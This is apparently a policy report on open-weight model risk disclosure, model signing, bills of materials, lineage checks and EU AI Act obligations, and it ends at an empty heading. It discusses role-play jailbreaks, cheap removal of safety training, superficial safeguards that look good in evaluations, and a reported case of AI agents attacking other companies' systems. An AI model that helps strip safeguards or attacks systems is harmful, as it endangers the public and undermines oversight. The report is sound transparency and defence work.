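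The Inkling card's statement of residual risk covers the model with its safeguards intact. Inkling sometimes complies when a user wraps a harmful request in role-play or phrases it indirectly, and the company advises developers to add filters around the model. That advice is useful to someone building a product, but an attacker with a private copy would leave the filters out. Readers of the card therefore have to take the company's word for how much risk remains without the safeguards.

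### How small increases add up

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied heavily on marginal risk, and there is a good argument for doing so. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little harm and deprives researchers and businesses of its benefits. Comparing a new model with what is already available also prevents critics from blaming it for information that anyone could find with a search engine.

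Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts agree an open model scoring 60 out of 100 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge would be unacceptable. The best open model scores 40, and developers consider an increase of less than five points too small to matter. If six developers release models one after another, the best score could pass 60 even though each developer considered its own increase too small to matter.

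| Release | Best open model so far | New model | Increase over the best | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 44 | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 48 | 52 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 52 | 56 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 56 | 60 | 4 | 20 |
| Sixth | 60 | 64 | 4 | 24 |

Every release passes, yet the fifth reaches the unacceptable level and the sixth exceeds it. This can happen without any developer lying or cheating. The developer of the sixth can correctly argue that a model at the unacceptable level is already available. The baseline never comes down because nobody can recall the earlier models.

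Measurement error makes the problem harder to see. If the test is accurate only to within five points, each developer can describe its increase as statistical noise. The total increase of 24 points is far too large to be noise, but no one compares the sixth model with the starting point.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could push capabilities up to High or beyond without any obvious jump, and they recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk. Their own model led DeepSeek's by three to five points, about the size of one step in the example, although nobody can convert points on their tests directly into danger. The baseline has also changed. Less than a year later, Inkling's model card compares it with newer open models and with none of the three in OpenAI's comparison. The card also has no dangerous-capability scores that a reader could compare with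 OpenAI's.

Developers could correct for this by reporting two more comparisons. The first would compare every release with the best open model as of a single fixed date. In the example, this would show an increase of 12 points by the third release, while there was still time to discuss it. The second would compare each release with a published limit, such as the 60 points above. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

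A fixed limit stops the fifth developer because that is the last point at which withholding a model would keep the unacceptable capability out of circulation. This can seem unfair, since the fifth developer adds no more than any of the four before it. The limit need not be permanent. Tse and colleagues point out that better cybersecurity, or checks by companies that make DNA to order, can let a society tolerate a capability that would have been too dangerous earlier. The developer should then argue openly for a higher limit instead of letting the baseline gradually pass the old one.

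Comparisons with closed models also need care. An open model that only matches o3's capabilities may still add risk, because OpenAI can monitor o3 and close suspicious accounts. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one.

### Does publishing the results help attackers?

Publishing such results may tell attackers which model to choose and how to alter it. A developer can reduce the second risk by reporting what it achieved and what it spent without explaining its method. OpenAI did roughly this. Wallace and colleagues described their approach only in outline and kept the altered weights private, judging that the benefits of transparency outweighed the remaining risk. METR and other outside reviewers received, in confidence, a detailed description of the training data and tasks.

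Hobbyists who want models without safeguards can already download plenty of altered ones. Publishing a low figure for the effort of removing safeguards might still attract some of them, but they would learn little from it. The figure would be more useful to a hospital choosing a model, or to an official who has read that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests.

Some test results should be kept secret. If testers find that a model gives serious help with a particular step in making a weapon, naming that step could guide an attacker. Before release, the developer can withhold the weights, which is better than publishing the finding. After release, when that is no longer possible, it would do better to give the details to the authorities and tell the public only the general area of concern.

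Leaving out the recipe also prevents outsiders from telling how hard the developer tried to remove the safeguards. A half-hearted attempt produces a reassuring result, and Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, developers have an incentive to rely on superficial safeguards that look good in evaluations. Independent researchers can expose a half-hearted attempt by attacking the same files and getting much more out of the model for much less money, but only if the developer has published a specific result and budget to compare against.

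### A specimen disclosure

The following model card entry would take less than a page. The model and its figures are invented, and the test is the one from the example above.

| Item | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Configuration tested | Version 1.0 of the released weights, without outside filters and with web search. We tested it as released, with refusals removed, and with refusals removed plus further training in biology. |
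| Attacker's budget | Removing refusals took one engineer two days and $400 of computing. For the further training we allowed four engineers, six weeks and $300,000. We did not test what a richer attacker could do. |
| Result | As released, 3 out of 100, because the model refused most questions. With refusals removed, 43. After further training, 48. |
| Comparison | The best open model on 1 June 2026 scored 45 after the same further training. The best on 1 June 2025 scored 33. Our limit for release is 60. |
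| Uncertainty | Each score could be off by 5 points, so our lead over the best current model may not be real. The test covers written answers, not laboratory work. Better methods could raise the score. |
| Outside review | A named laboratory saw our full method in confidence. Its statement, including the recommendations we rejected, is public. |

The first item prevents the developer from reporting only the score of 3. The budget shows that a determined amateur could reach 43, whereas reaching 48 requires a well-funded team. Giving the rival model the same training avoids the mismatch in the gpt-oss study, but the developer must pay for a second expensive experiment. A small developer might have to share that cost with others or rely on an outside laboratory.

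The model is only three points ahead of its best current rival, but 15 points ahead of the best open model a year earlier, in 2025. It is 12 points below the limit, so at that rate the next year's releases would exceed the limit.

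## How can a downloader verify what a model is and where it came from?

Hubs hold many copies of popular models under similar names, so downloaders need a way to tell whether a model card describes the files they have. A digital signature can show who published a set of files and whether the files have changed since. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that went into a model, can show what the model is derived from if whoever wrote it was honest.

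### How model signing works

Signatures and bills of materials both identify files by their hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash when a modern hashing method is used.

A model usually consists of several files that only work together. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing all of them at once, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. Publishers can use it with Sigstore, an open-source signing project. The process then has five steps:

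1. The publisher's program computes a hash of each file.
2. It writes a manifest, which, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, lists the path of each file next to its hash.
3. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a work email. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a temporary key to that account, and the program signs the whole manifest with the key.
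4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log to which anyone can add but from which nobody can quietly delete.
5. The downloader's program computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. The downloader also has to enter the identity they expect and the login provider that vouches for it.

The signature is a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. A company can also sign with its own long-term keys, without Sigstore's log. But the log lets a publisher search for signatures made in its name and so discover that someone has stolen its account.

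The last step is easy to get wrong because a forger can tamper with a model and sign it from their own account, and the signature will still be valid. A downloader can detect the forgery only if they know which account the real developer uses.

### What goes into a bill of materials

Software companies list the components of their products in software bills of materials, and the two main formats now cover AI. SPDX (2024), the System Package Data Exchange, has one set of fields for AI models and another for datasets. In CycloneDX, a model is one type of component and has a structured model card attached. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made version 1.7 of CycloneDX an industry standard.

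| Information | In SPDX 3.0 | In CycloneDX | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, version and source | Package fields | Component fields | A program, from the hub |
| File hashes | Integrity fields | Component hashes | A program, from the files |
| Licence | Licence relationships | Component licences | A program, by copying what the developer declared |
| Architecture and training settings | AI profile | Model parameters | A program in part; the developer for most training settings |
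| Parent model | "Descendant of" relationship | Ancestors, under "pedigree" | Whoever altered the model |
| Training data | "Trained on" relationship | Datasets, under model parameters | The developer |
| How the data was collected, and its known biases | Dataset profile | Dataset description and governance | The developer or the dataset's creator |
| Test results | Metrics | Quantitative analysis | The developer, or a program that runs the tests |
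| Limitations and risks | Limitation and safety risk assessment | Considerations | The developer |

A developer can produce a valid bill of materials in either SPDX or CycloneDX without disclosing anything about training data or risk. SPDX's *AI* profile requires a licence entry for each model, but *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists the *limitation* field as optional. The only top-level fields a CycloneDX file must include are the format name and the specification version.

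*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined how much such records contain in practice by running an automatic generator on 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The generator collects what it can find in a model's repository, writes a CycloneDX file and scores the file's completeness out of 100.

The mean score was 54.31, but this is inflated because the generator awards 20 points for basic fields that it fills in itself. Even the worst record scored 46.6. Every record had a name and a version, and 73.14% had a licence. Only 39.35% had any information on datasets, 16.74% on technical limitations and 9.76% on safety risks. Nearly all had a description, but all except 211 of these were placeholder text.

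The generator probably caused some of these gaps. None of the records, which cover almost 98,000 models, had an entry for intended use, although many model cards have a section on it. This suggests that the program can't find the information, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect the results. The study is better evidence of what software can currently collect than of what developers have written. The gaps are still a serious problem for machine-readable records, which may omit warnings written in ordinary prose.

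Developers who document one thing also tend to document others. Among models with both a linked paper and a declared dataset, 49.04% had an entry on limitations, compared with 7.16% of those with neither.

### One model and its compressed copy

Suppose a developer called Alder publishes a model, Alder-7B, in three files and signs them from its company account. A user downloads the files. Later, a hobbyist compresses the model to fit on a laptop and uploads the compressed version. The table gives the first characters of each hash, which are invented for this example.

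| File | Alder's manifest | User's download | Hobbyist's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9f3a | 9f3a | 41c7 |
| Configuration | 2be0 | 2be0 | d85e |
| Tokenizer (splits text into pieces for the model) | 77d1 | 77d1 | 77d1 |

The user's hashes all match, the signature is valid and the account is Alder's, so the user has exactly the files that Alder signed.

The same check fails on the hobbyist's copy because compression changed the weights and the configuration, which records how the weights are stored. The tokenizer is identical, but the signature covers the whole manifest, so one matching file isn't enough. The failure is correct because these are no longer Alder's files, but the program can't distinguish honest compression from sabotage. The hobbyist can't sign the new files as Alder.

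What the hobbyist can do is sign a new manifest from their own account and publish a bill of materials that points to the parent:

| Entry | What the hobbyist writes |
|---|---|
| Model | Alder-7B, 4-bit version, weights hash 41c7 |
| Supplier | The hobbyist's account |
| Origin | Alder |
| Parent | Alder-7B version 1.0, weights hash 9f3a |
| Change | Compressed to 4 bits per weight, with the tool, its version and its settings |
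| Safety tests since the change | None |

The separate entries for supplier and origin come from *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo by Friedman and Leiserson (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Friedman and Leiserson also warn against relying on a model's name, because people reuse and abbreviate names. Identifying the parent model by its hash avoids that problem.

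A downloader can now verify the hobbyist's signature, find the original release and read Alder's model card, knowing that its safety scores are for the parent. They still have only the hobbyist's word that compression was the only change. If the compression tool gives the same output every time, they could check this by running it on Alder's original with the same settings and comparing the hashes. With a fine-tuned model this is rarely possible, because they would need the training data and enough computing power to repeat the training.

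### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular account or key signed exactly these files. The model may still be unsafe, its developer may have had no right to the training data, and its model card may be false. At launch, OMS did not cover most of this information. Maruseac and colleagues describe plans to add training data sources and other details, but a signature over those details would prove only that the publisher claimed them.

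Such proof is still useful to a regulator or a journalist. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) points out that without signatures, people can deny having made changes to a model. If a developer signs its model card together with the weights, it can't later claim that someone else wrote the card or that the card described a different version. A signature helps less when the signer is a pseudonymous hobbyist, because no one knows whom to question.

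Signing also doesn't help people who use a model through a hosting company, because they never receive the files and can't hash them. This matters because some hosts alter models without fully disclosing the changes.

Stronger evidence would have to come from the training process. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that writes and signs a bill of materials while training runs, including hashes of the datasets. Other systems use special hardware to attest to what happened during training. These tools make it harder for a developer to later list a more respectable dataset than the one used. But the developer has to set them up before training starts, and a hash of a dataset does not show whether its contents were lawful.

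### How many publishers sign their models

Hugging Face lets publishers sign "commits", which are individual changes to a repository, but very few were doing so in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found about 1,240 signed commits among 2.02 million in 2023, or roughly one in 1,600. Hugging Face's interface marked only 296 of the signatures as valid. The researchers couldn't find out what was wrong with the others because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys and declined to share them.

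Other software registries, where programmers download ready-made components, did much better at signing when they made it compulsory or easy. Maven Central, the main registry for the Java language, has required signatures since 2005, and 97.1% of its files were signed in 2023, although more than a quarter of the signatures were invalid. On Docker Hub only 1.0% were signed, but all the signatures were valid because the signing tool handles the difficult parts. Signing declined on PyPI, the Python registry, when it stopped promoting signatures in 2018. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in a widely used product, produced no statistically significant increase in signing at any of the three registries tested. This suggests that a rule or a good tool from the hub would improve model signing more than another major attack would.

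These counts predate OMS, which is easier to use and signs the model files themselves. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification and so has an interest in its success, says that two model hubs, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are adopting it. This claim doesn't include Hugging Face. The package index entry for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still classed the software as "alpha", meaning an early version.

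### Can anyone trust a declared parent?

On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the model theirs was derived from in a metadata field called *base_model*. According to *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking ancestry, the field is optional, unverified and often empty. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.92 million models had the field filled in and 7.1% had a declared training dataset.

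The 70% of uploaders aren't necessarily hiding something, since a model trained from scratch has no parent to declare and many repositories are probably abandoned experiments. Only 7.7% had even one "like". The much higher figure for datasets in the study by Erfan and colleagues also suggests that models people actually download have better records. But missing links cause trouble. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 36.0% of model producers and 22.1% of users said that models often can't be traced to their parents.

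Declared parentage can also be wrong. In September 2024 the publisher of Reflection-70B marketed it as a breakthrough in fine-tuning. *modelDNA* recounts that outsiders then compared its weights with those of existing models and found that the claims did not hold up. They could check because the weights were open, and a signature would not have exposed the problem.

Researchers are now automating such comparisons. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares features of the weights that are distinctive to each model and survive later changes. On the paper's benchmarks, the method perfectly separated fine-tuned, merged and compressed descendants from unrelated models. It also correctly sorted ten public models into three relatives of LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated ones, an encouraging result from a small test.

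The method has limits that matter when someone's reputation is at stake. Its score is symmetric, so it can show that two models are related but not which came first. It works only on models with compatible structures. It also treats a model trained on another model's answers as unrelated to that model, because the two share no weights, so it can't replace the disclosure of upstream models in the proposed safety card. *modelDNA* reports probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts because its designers consider a false accusation worse than failing to detect a real relationship.

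Watermarks, which are hidden marks, can also help identify a model or its output. But Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks for attributing content can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning or merging, the changes that create derivatives.

### What governments have asked for

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published "minimum elements" for AI bills of materials. Despite the name, these elements are not mandatory. They build on the group's 2025 outline, described in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They also add to the general requirements for software bills of materials, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July 2026.

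The list has about 50 elements in seven groups: the record itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For models it includes a hash, the producer and the licence. For datasets it includes where the data came from and how it was collected. It handles parent models less well, because it puts lineage under "model description", together with capabilities and limitations, where a developer might describe the parent in prose instead of giving a link that software can follow. A careful developer can still record the parent properly, because a separate element for dependencies allows a "derived from" link.

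Friedman and Leiserson object that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum, and that entries such as "security controls" are too vague for companies to fill in consistently. They propose starting with a shorter list of information suppliers can already provide. They would keep some difficult fields, including the origin of the training data, even though many large developers treat it as a trade secret. A supplier that doesn't know or won't disclose the information would have to say so in writing.

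An explicit "not disclosed" is more useful than a blank, which might mean the developer forgot, didn't know or refused. A buyer can ask about a refusal. Friedman and Leiserson also suggest that governments and other buyers could immediately require suppliers to keep track of their components and answer questions about them. Answering a buyer's questions comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than publishing a list does, because the buyer can decline to buy if the answer is poor.

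### Would a warning reach the derivatives?

Suppose testers discover a dangerous fault in Alder-7B and publish a warning that includes the hash of its weights, 9f3a. Anyone with a copy can compute its hash and learn within minutes whether they have the faulty version, whatever the file is called. A hub can search its bills of materials for the same hash, find the hobbyist's compressed copy and put a notice on its page. The same links help people trace an incident back to its source.

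A fault in a parent model may not survive in a compressed copy, so someone still has to test the copy. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees from the metadata and model cards of 1.86 million models, which shows that software can trace links between parents and descendants on a large scale where those links exist. It also finds that two models with the same parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. A warning about a parent is therefore a reason to test its descendants, not proof that they are faulty.

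Missing entries quickly reduce the number of derived models a warning can reach. If, for illustration, 70% of uploaders name the immediate parent, a search through these links finds 70% of the children, 49% of the grandchildren and 34% of the generation after that. When one uploader leaves the field blank, the search misses that model and every later model in its branch, even if all the other uploaders filled in theirs.

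A false entry does more damage than a blank one. If someone builds on Alder-7B but names a different parent, users of the faulty derivative get no warning and may even feel reassured, because the record names a model with no known faults. If someone wrongly names Alder-7B as the parent, the hub puts a warning on a model that may be fine. A signature prevents neither problem, but it does show who made the false claim.

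A hub could catch many of these errors by comparing the weights of new uploads with those of well-known models. It would do best to ask the uploader to explain any mismatch rather than make an accusation that could be false. Even then, a notice on a web page will not reach someone who has already downloaded the model and never returns to the page.

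## What does the EU AI Act require open developers to disclose, and what does the exemption remove?

Developers mostly decide for themselves what goes into a model card or a bill of materials, but the EU AI Act requires some disclosures from developers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that others can build into many systems. It exempts some open models from part of these duties. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

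The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give the most detailed account of which developers have which obligations under the Act. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### The four duties in Article 53(1)

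The Act places its duties on the "provider", normally whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. Uploading a model to a hub for download counts. The provider is then the developer, not the hub. Article 53(1) requires four things of a provider:

1. **Technical documentation.** The provider records how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, keeps the record up to date, and hands it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.
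2. **Information for downstream providers.** Companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems must be able to get documentation that helps them do so.
3. **A copyright policy.** The provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which rights holders opt out of having their work mined for data.
4. **A training-content summary.** The provider publishes a summary of what it trained the model on, using the Commission's template.

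Of these, only the summary has to be public. The technical documentation is for regulators, who may never ask for it.

Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before they put a model on the EU market, which gives the AI Office someone local to deal with.

Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This covers DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, whose developers disclosed little about risk in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The delay may also cover some newer versions built on an old base model, because the European Commission treats everything a provider later develops from the same large training run as one model.

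### What open-source status removes

Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation and from giving information to downstream providers. Article 54(6) exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

The European Commission takes its reasons for the exemption from the Act's preamble. Open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. They also count as highly transparent if the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, so there is less need for further transparency duties. But publishing the weights does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law, so the last two duties still apply.

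To qualify for the exemption, an open developer must also publish information on how to use the model, including at least its types of input and output, its capabilities, its limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system. Closed providers can give much of this information to their business customers privately.

This gives model cards some legal weight. Hugging Face's standard templates make the section on limitations optional, but a developer that publishes nothing about limitations anywhere could lose the exemption and have to provide the full technical documentation. The requirement is easy to meet, however. The Commission wants the information to be clear and specific enough for people to use and modify the model but does not ask for test results, so the single sentence on bias in the minimal card that Tang and colleagues reprinted might be enough.

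### Why models with systemic risk get no relief

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also add a model that falls below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

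The guidelines give little argument for this rule, but the Act's definition of systemic risk suggests a reason. It covers serious harms that can spread "at scale across the value chain", and a model file that anyone may copy spreads easily. Being able to inspect the weights does not by itself reduce that risk.

The provider of such a model must meet all four duties in Article 53, no matter how open the licence is. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold, so the notice may be due before training ends. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks.

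A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category because it is less capable than the leading models. The European Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe enough to leave the category, because it treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk rather than as evidence that the risk is absent. This is sensible for open weights, since a downloader can remove the safeguards.

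### Which releases count as free and open-source

The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, including in modified form. The developer also can't charge for these rights. The table applies the Commission's tests to common features of a release.

| Feature of the release | Does the exemption survive? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
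| Derivatives must carry the same or a comparable licence | Yes |
| The developer verifies users for security, without discriminating by country | Yes |
| The licence forbids specific uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights | Yes, if the ban is proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory |
| The licence allows only research or non-commercial use | No |
| Companies above a certain number of users need another licence | No |
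| Users may not redistribute the model | No |
| The developer sells optional support or a premium version | Yes |
| Users have to buy support or training to get the model | No |
| The model is available only on the developer's own website, which carries paid advertisements | No |
| Users must hand over personal data for purposes other than security | No |

Most of the popular models that Chae and colleagues examined would pass the licence test because they use permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which contain none of the forbidden restrictions.

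Acceptable use policies are harder to judge when the licence makes them binding. The Commission's guidelines state that a licence should allow use without restrictions other than those on attribution and redistribution, but a few paragraphs later they permit "specific, safety-oriented terms" against dangerous uses. A ban on developing biological weapons would presumably be allowed. A ban on all "harmful" uses is less specific, so a developer that relies on the exemption would be safer with a short list of serious dangers than with a long list that includes uses that would merely embarrass it.

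Developers can still make money under the rule on charging. A company that offers the weights free of charge can sell hosting for the same model, as long as the hosting is optional. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as charging.

### Three models, three sets of duties

A developer first has to determine whether its model is general-purpose. The European Commission presumes that it is if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) on a large amount of data takes about 10^23 operations. The test is only indicative, so a model trained with ten times the threshold is still not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

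For an ordinary large language model that uses all its parameters to process each piece of text, the Commission gives an approximate formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words into which the developer splits the training text. Three examples give:

- 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22
- 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23
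- 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25

The next table lists the duties of each model's provider under a licence that qualifies for the exemption, then under one that permits only research.

| Model | Likely category | Free and open-source licence | Research-only licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Not general-purpose | None of the duties in Articles 53 and 54 | The same |
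| 8 billion parameters | General-purpose | Copyright policy and training-content summary | All four Article 53 duties, and a representative if the provider is outside the EU |
| 405 billion parameters | General-purpose with systemic risk | All four duties, a representative if outside the EU, and the systemic-risk duties | The same |

Changing the licence affects only the middle model, because under any licence the smallest is outside these rules and the largest gets no exemption. The exemption therefore matters only for models trained with roughly 10^23 to 10^25 operations, a hundredfold range. If the 8-billion-parameter model's licence forbade only its use in making weapons, its provider would probably keep the exemption.

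The smallest model, at 8.4 × 10^22, is close to the 10^23 threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, and adding 30% would put the model just over. If it had been trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, the formula would put it at the threshold without that margin.

Training compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do, as the Commission admits. A developer that trains a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model. The small model can thus inherit abilities that its compute figure does not reflect. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk, but only if it became aware of the model.

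### When someone who modifies a model becomes a provider

Article 53 doesn't specify when a person who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result. According to the European Commission, a modifier becomes the provider of the new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

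For the 8-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original compute is 2.4 × 10^23 operations, or further training on about 5 trillion tokens. A hobbyist who fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens uses about 4.8 × 10^18 operations, or 1/150,000 of the original compute. Compressing the model without further training falls even further below the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly for the future.

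A modifier who crosses the threshold must prepare documentation, a copyright policy and a training-content summary for the modification alone, and can claim the open-source exemption on the same terms as anyone else. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

A high threshold makes sense because many of the models on Hugging Face are small variations on others, and a legal file for each would overwhelm the AI Office. But compute is a poor measure of the modifications that matter most for safety. Undoing safety training takes very little compute, so a person can make a model far more dangerous while staying thousands of times below the threshold. Since the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still treat that person as a provider on the ground that the systemic risk has changed, but it would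 then need to find out who is behind the user name.

Developers outside the EU can also avoid these duties by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. If another company still builds the model into a product for that market, that company becomes the model's provider and takes on the duties, even though it did not train the model and may know little about the training data.

### What the AI Office can do about missing disclosures

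The Commission can request information, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. Withdrawal would not affect existing copies, so a fine is the more credible threat for open models. The fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion.

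The Commission could fine a provider just for failing to publish a summary of its training content, though it may set a lower fine if the provider followed an approved code of practice.

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its formal powers when those are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It has also opened a channel for complaints from companies that build on general-purpose models and another for whistleblowers who work with providers, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Whistleblowers could matter a good deal for open models because only insiders know which tests a developer skipped, even when anyone can examine the weights.

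### The first requests for information

The AI Office most likely sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) both give that date. An article on the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had already gone out. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, which *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) says she published on the weekend of 29 August.

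One set of requests covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies were asked how they complied with copyright law and told to supply the summary.

The AI Office probably pursued about 20 companies over missing summaries, rather than the more than 30 that Mondaq reports. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who gave "more than 30" as the total for the safety and copyright questions combined. Virkkunen later broke the total down, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She said about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions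 and about 20 received those on copyright and training data, which fits Regnier's total.

The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed in October that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Chinese companies make many of the best-known open models, so the requests probably reached some open developers, but outsiders cannot tell how many or what they had failed to publish. An unpublished list of 30 companies is almost useless as a reputational sanction.

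The letters were titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler remarks that they were less simple than that. According to Mondaq, a provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as for other breaches. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that by 9 November the companies had answered the initial request and the AI Office was analysing their replies. The AI Office had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked other companies' systems. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations were possible.

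### Who signed the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can expect the AI Office to focus on whether they follow the code. Providers that do not sign have to explain how else they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information.

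Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral from the Commission's list of signatories. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. (A different code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories, and the two are easy to confuse.)

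Signing did not guarantee disclosure. In March 2026, seven months after the duty took effect, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only a few public training-content summaries, particularly from open-source developers, and none from OpenAI or Google. The same month, an AI Office official said that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026). Some of the delay was lawful because developers had extra time to comply for older models. It is not yet clear whether the August requests have led any company to publish a summary it would otherwise have withheld.

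### Did the 2026 Omnibus change these duties?

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, seems to have left open developers' duties unchanged. Its main changes, to other parts of the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

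A week after the Omnibus took effect, the European Commission still listed documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content among the duties of general-purpose AI providers. In October, Arab 48 described the open-source exemption in the same terms as the 2025 guidelines, with the copyright policy and summary still compulsory and no exemption for models with systemic risk. This is good evidence that the Omnibus did not change the substance of these rules, although the wording of Articles 53 and 54 may have changed slightly.

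### Is the exemption a fair reward for openness?

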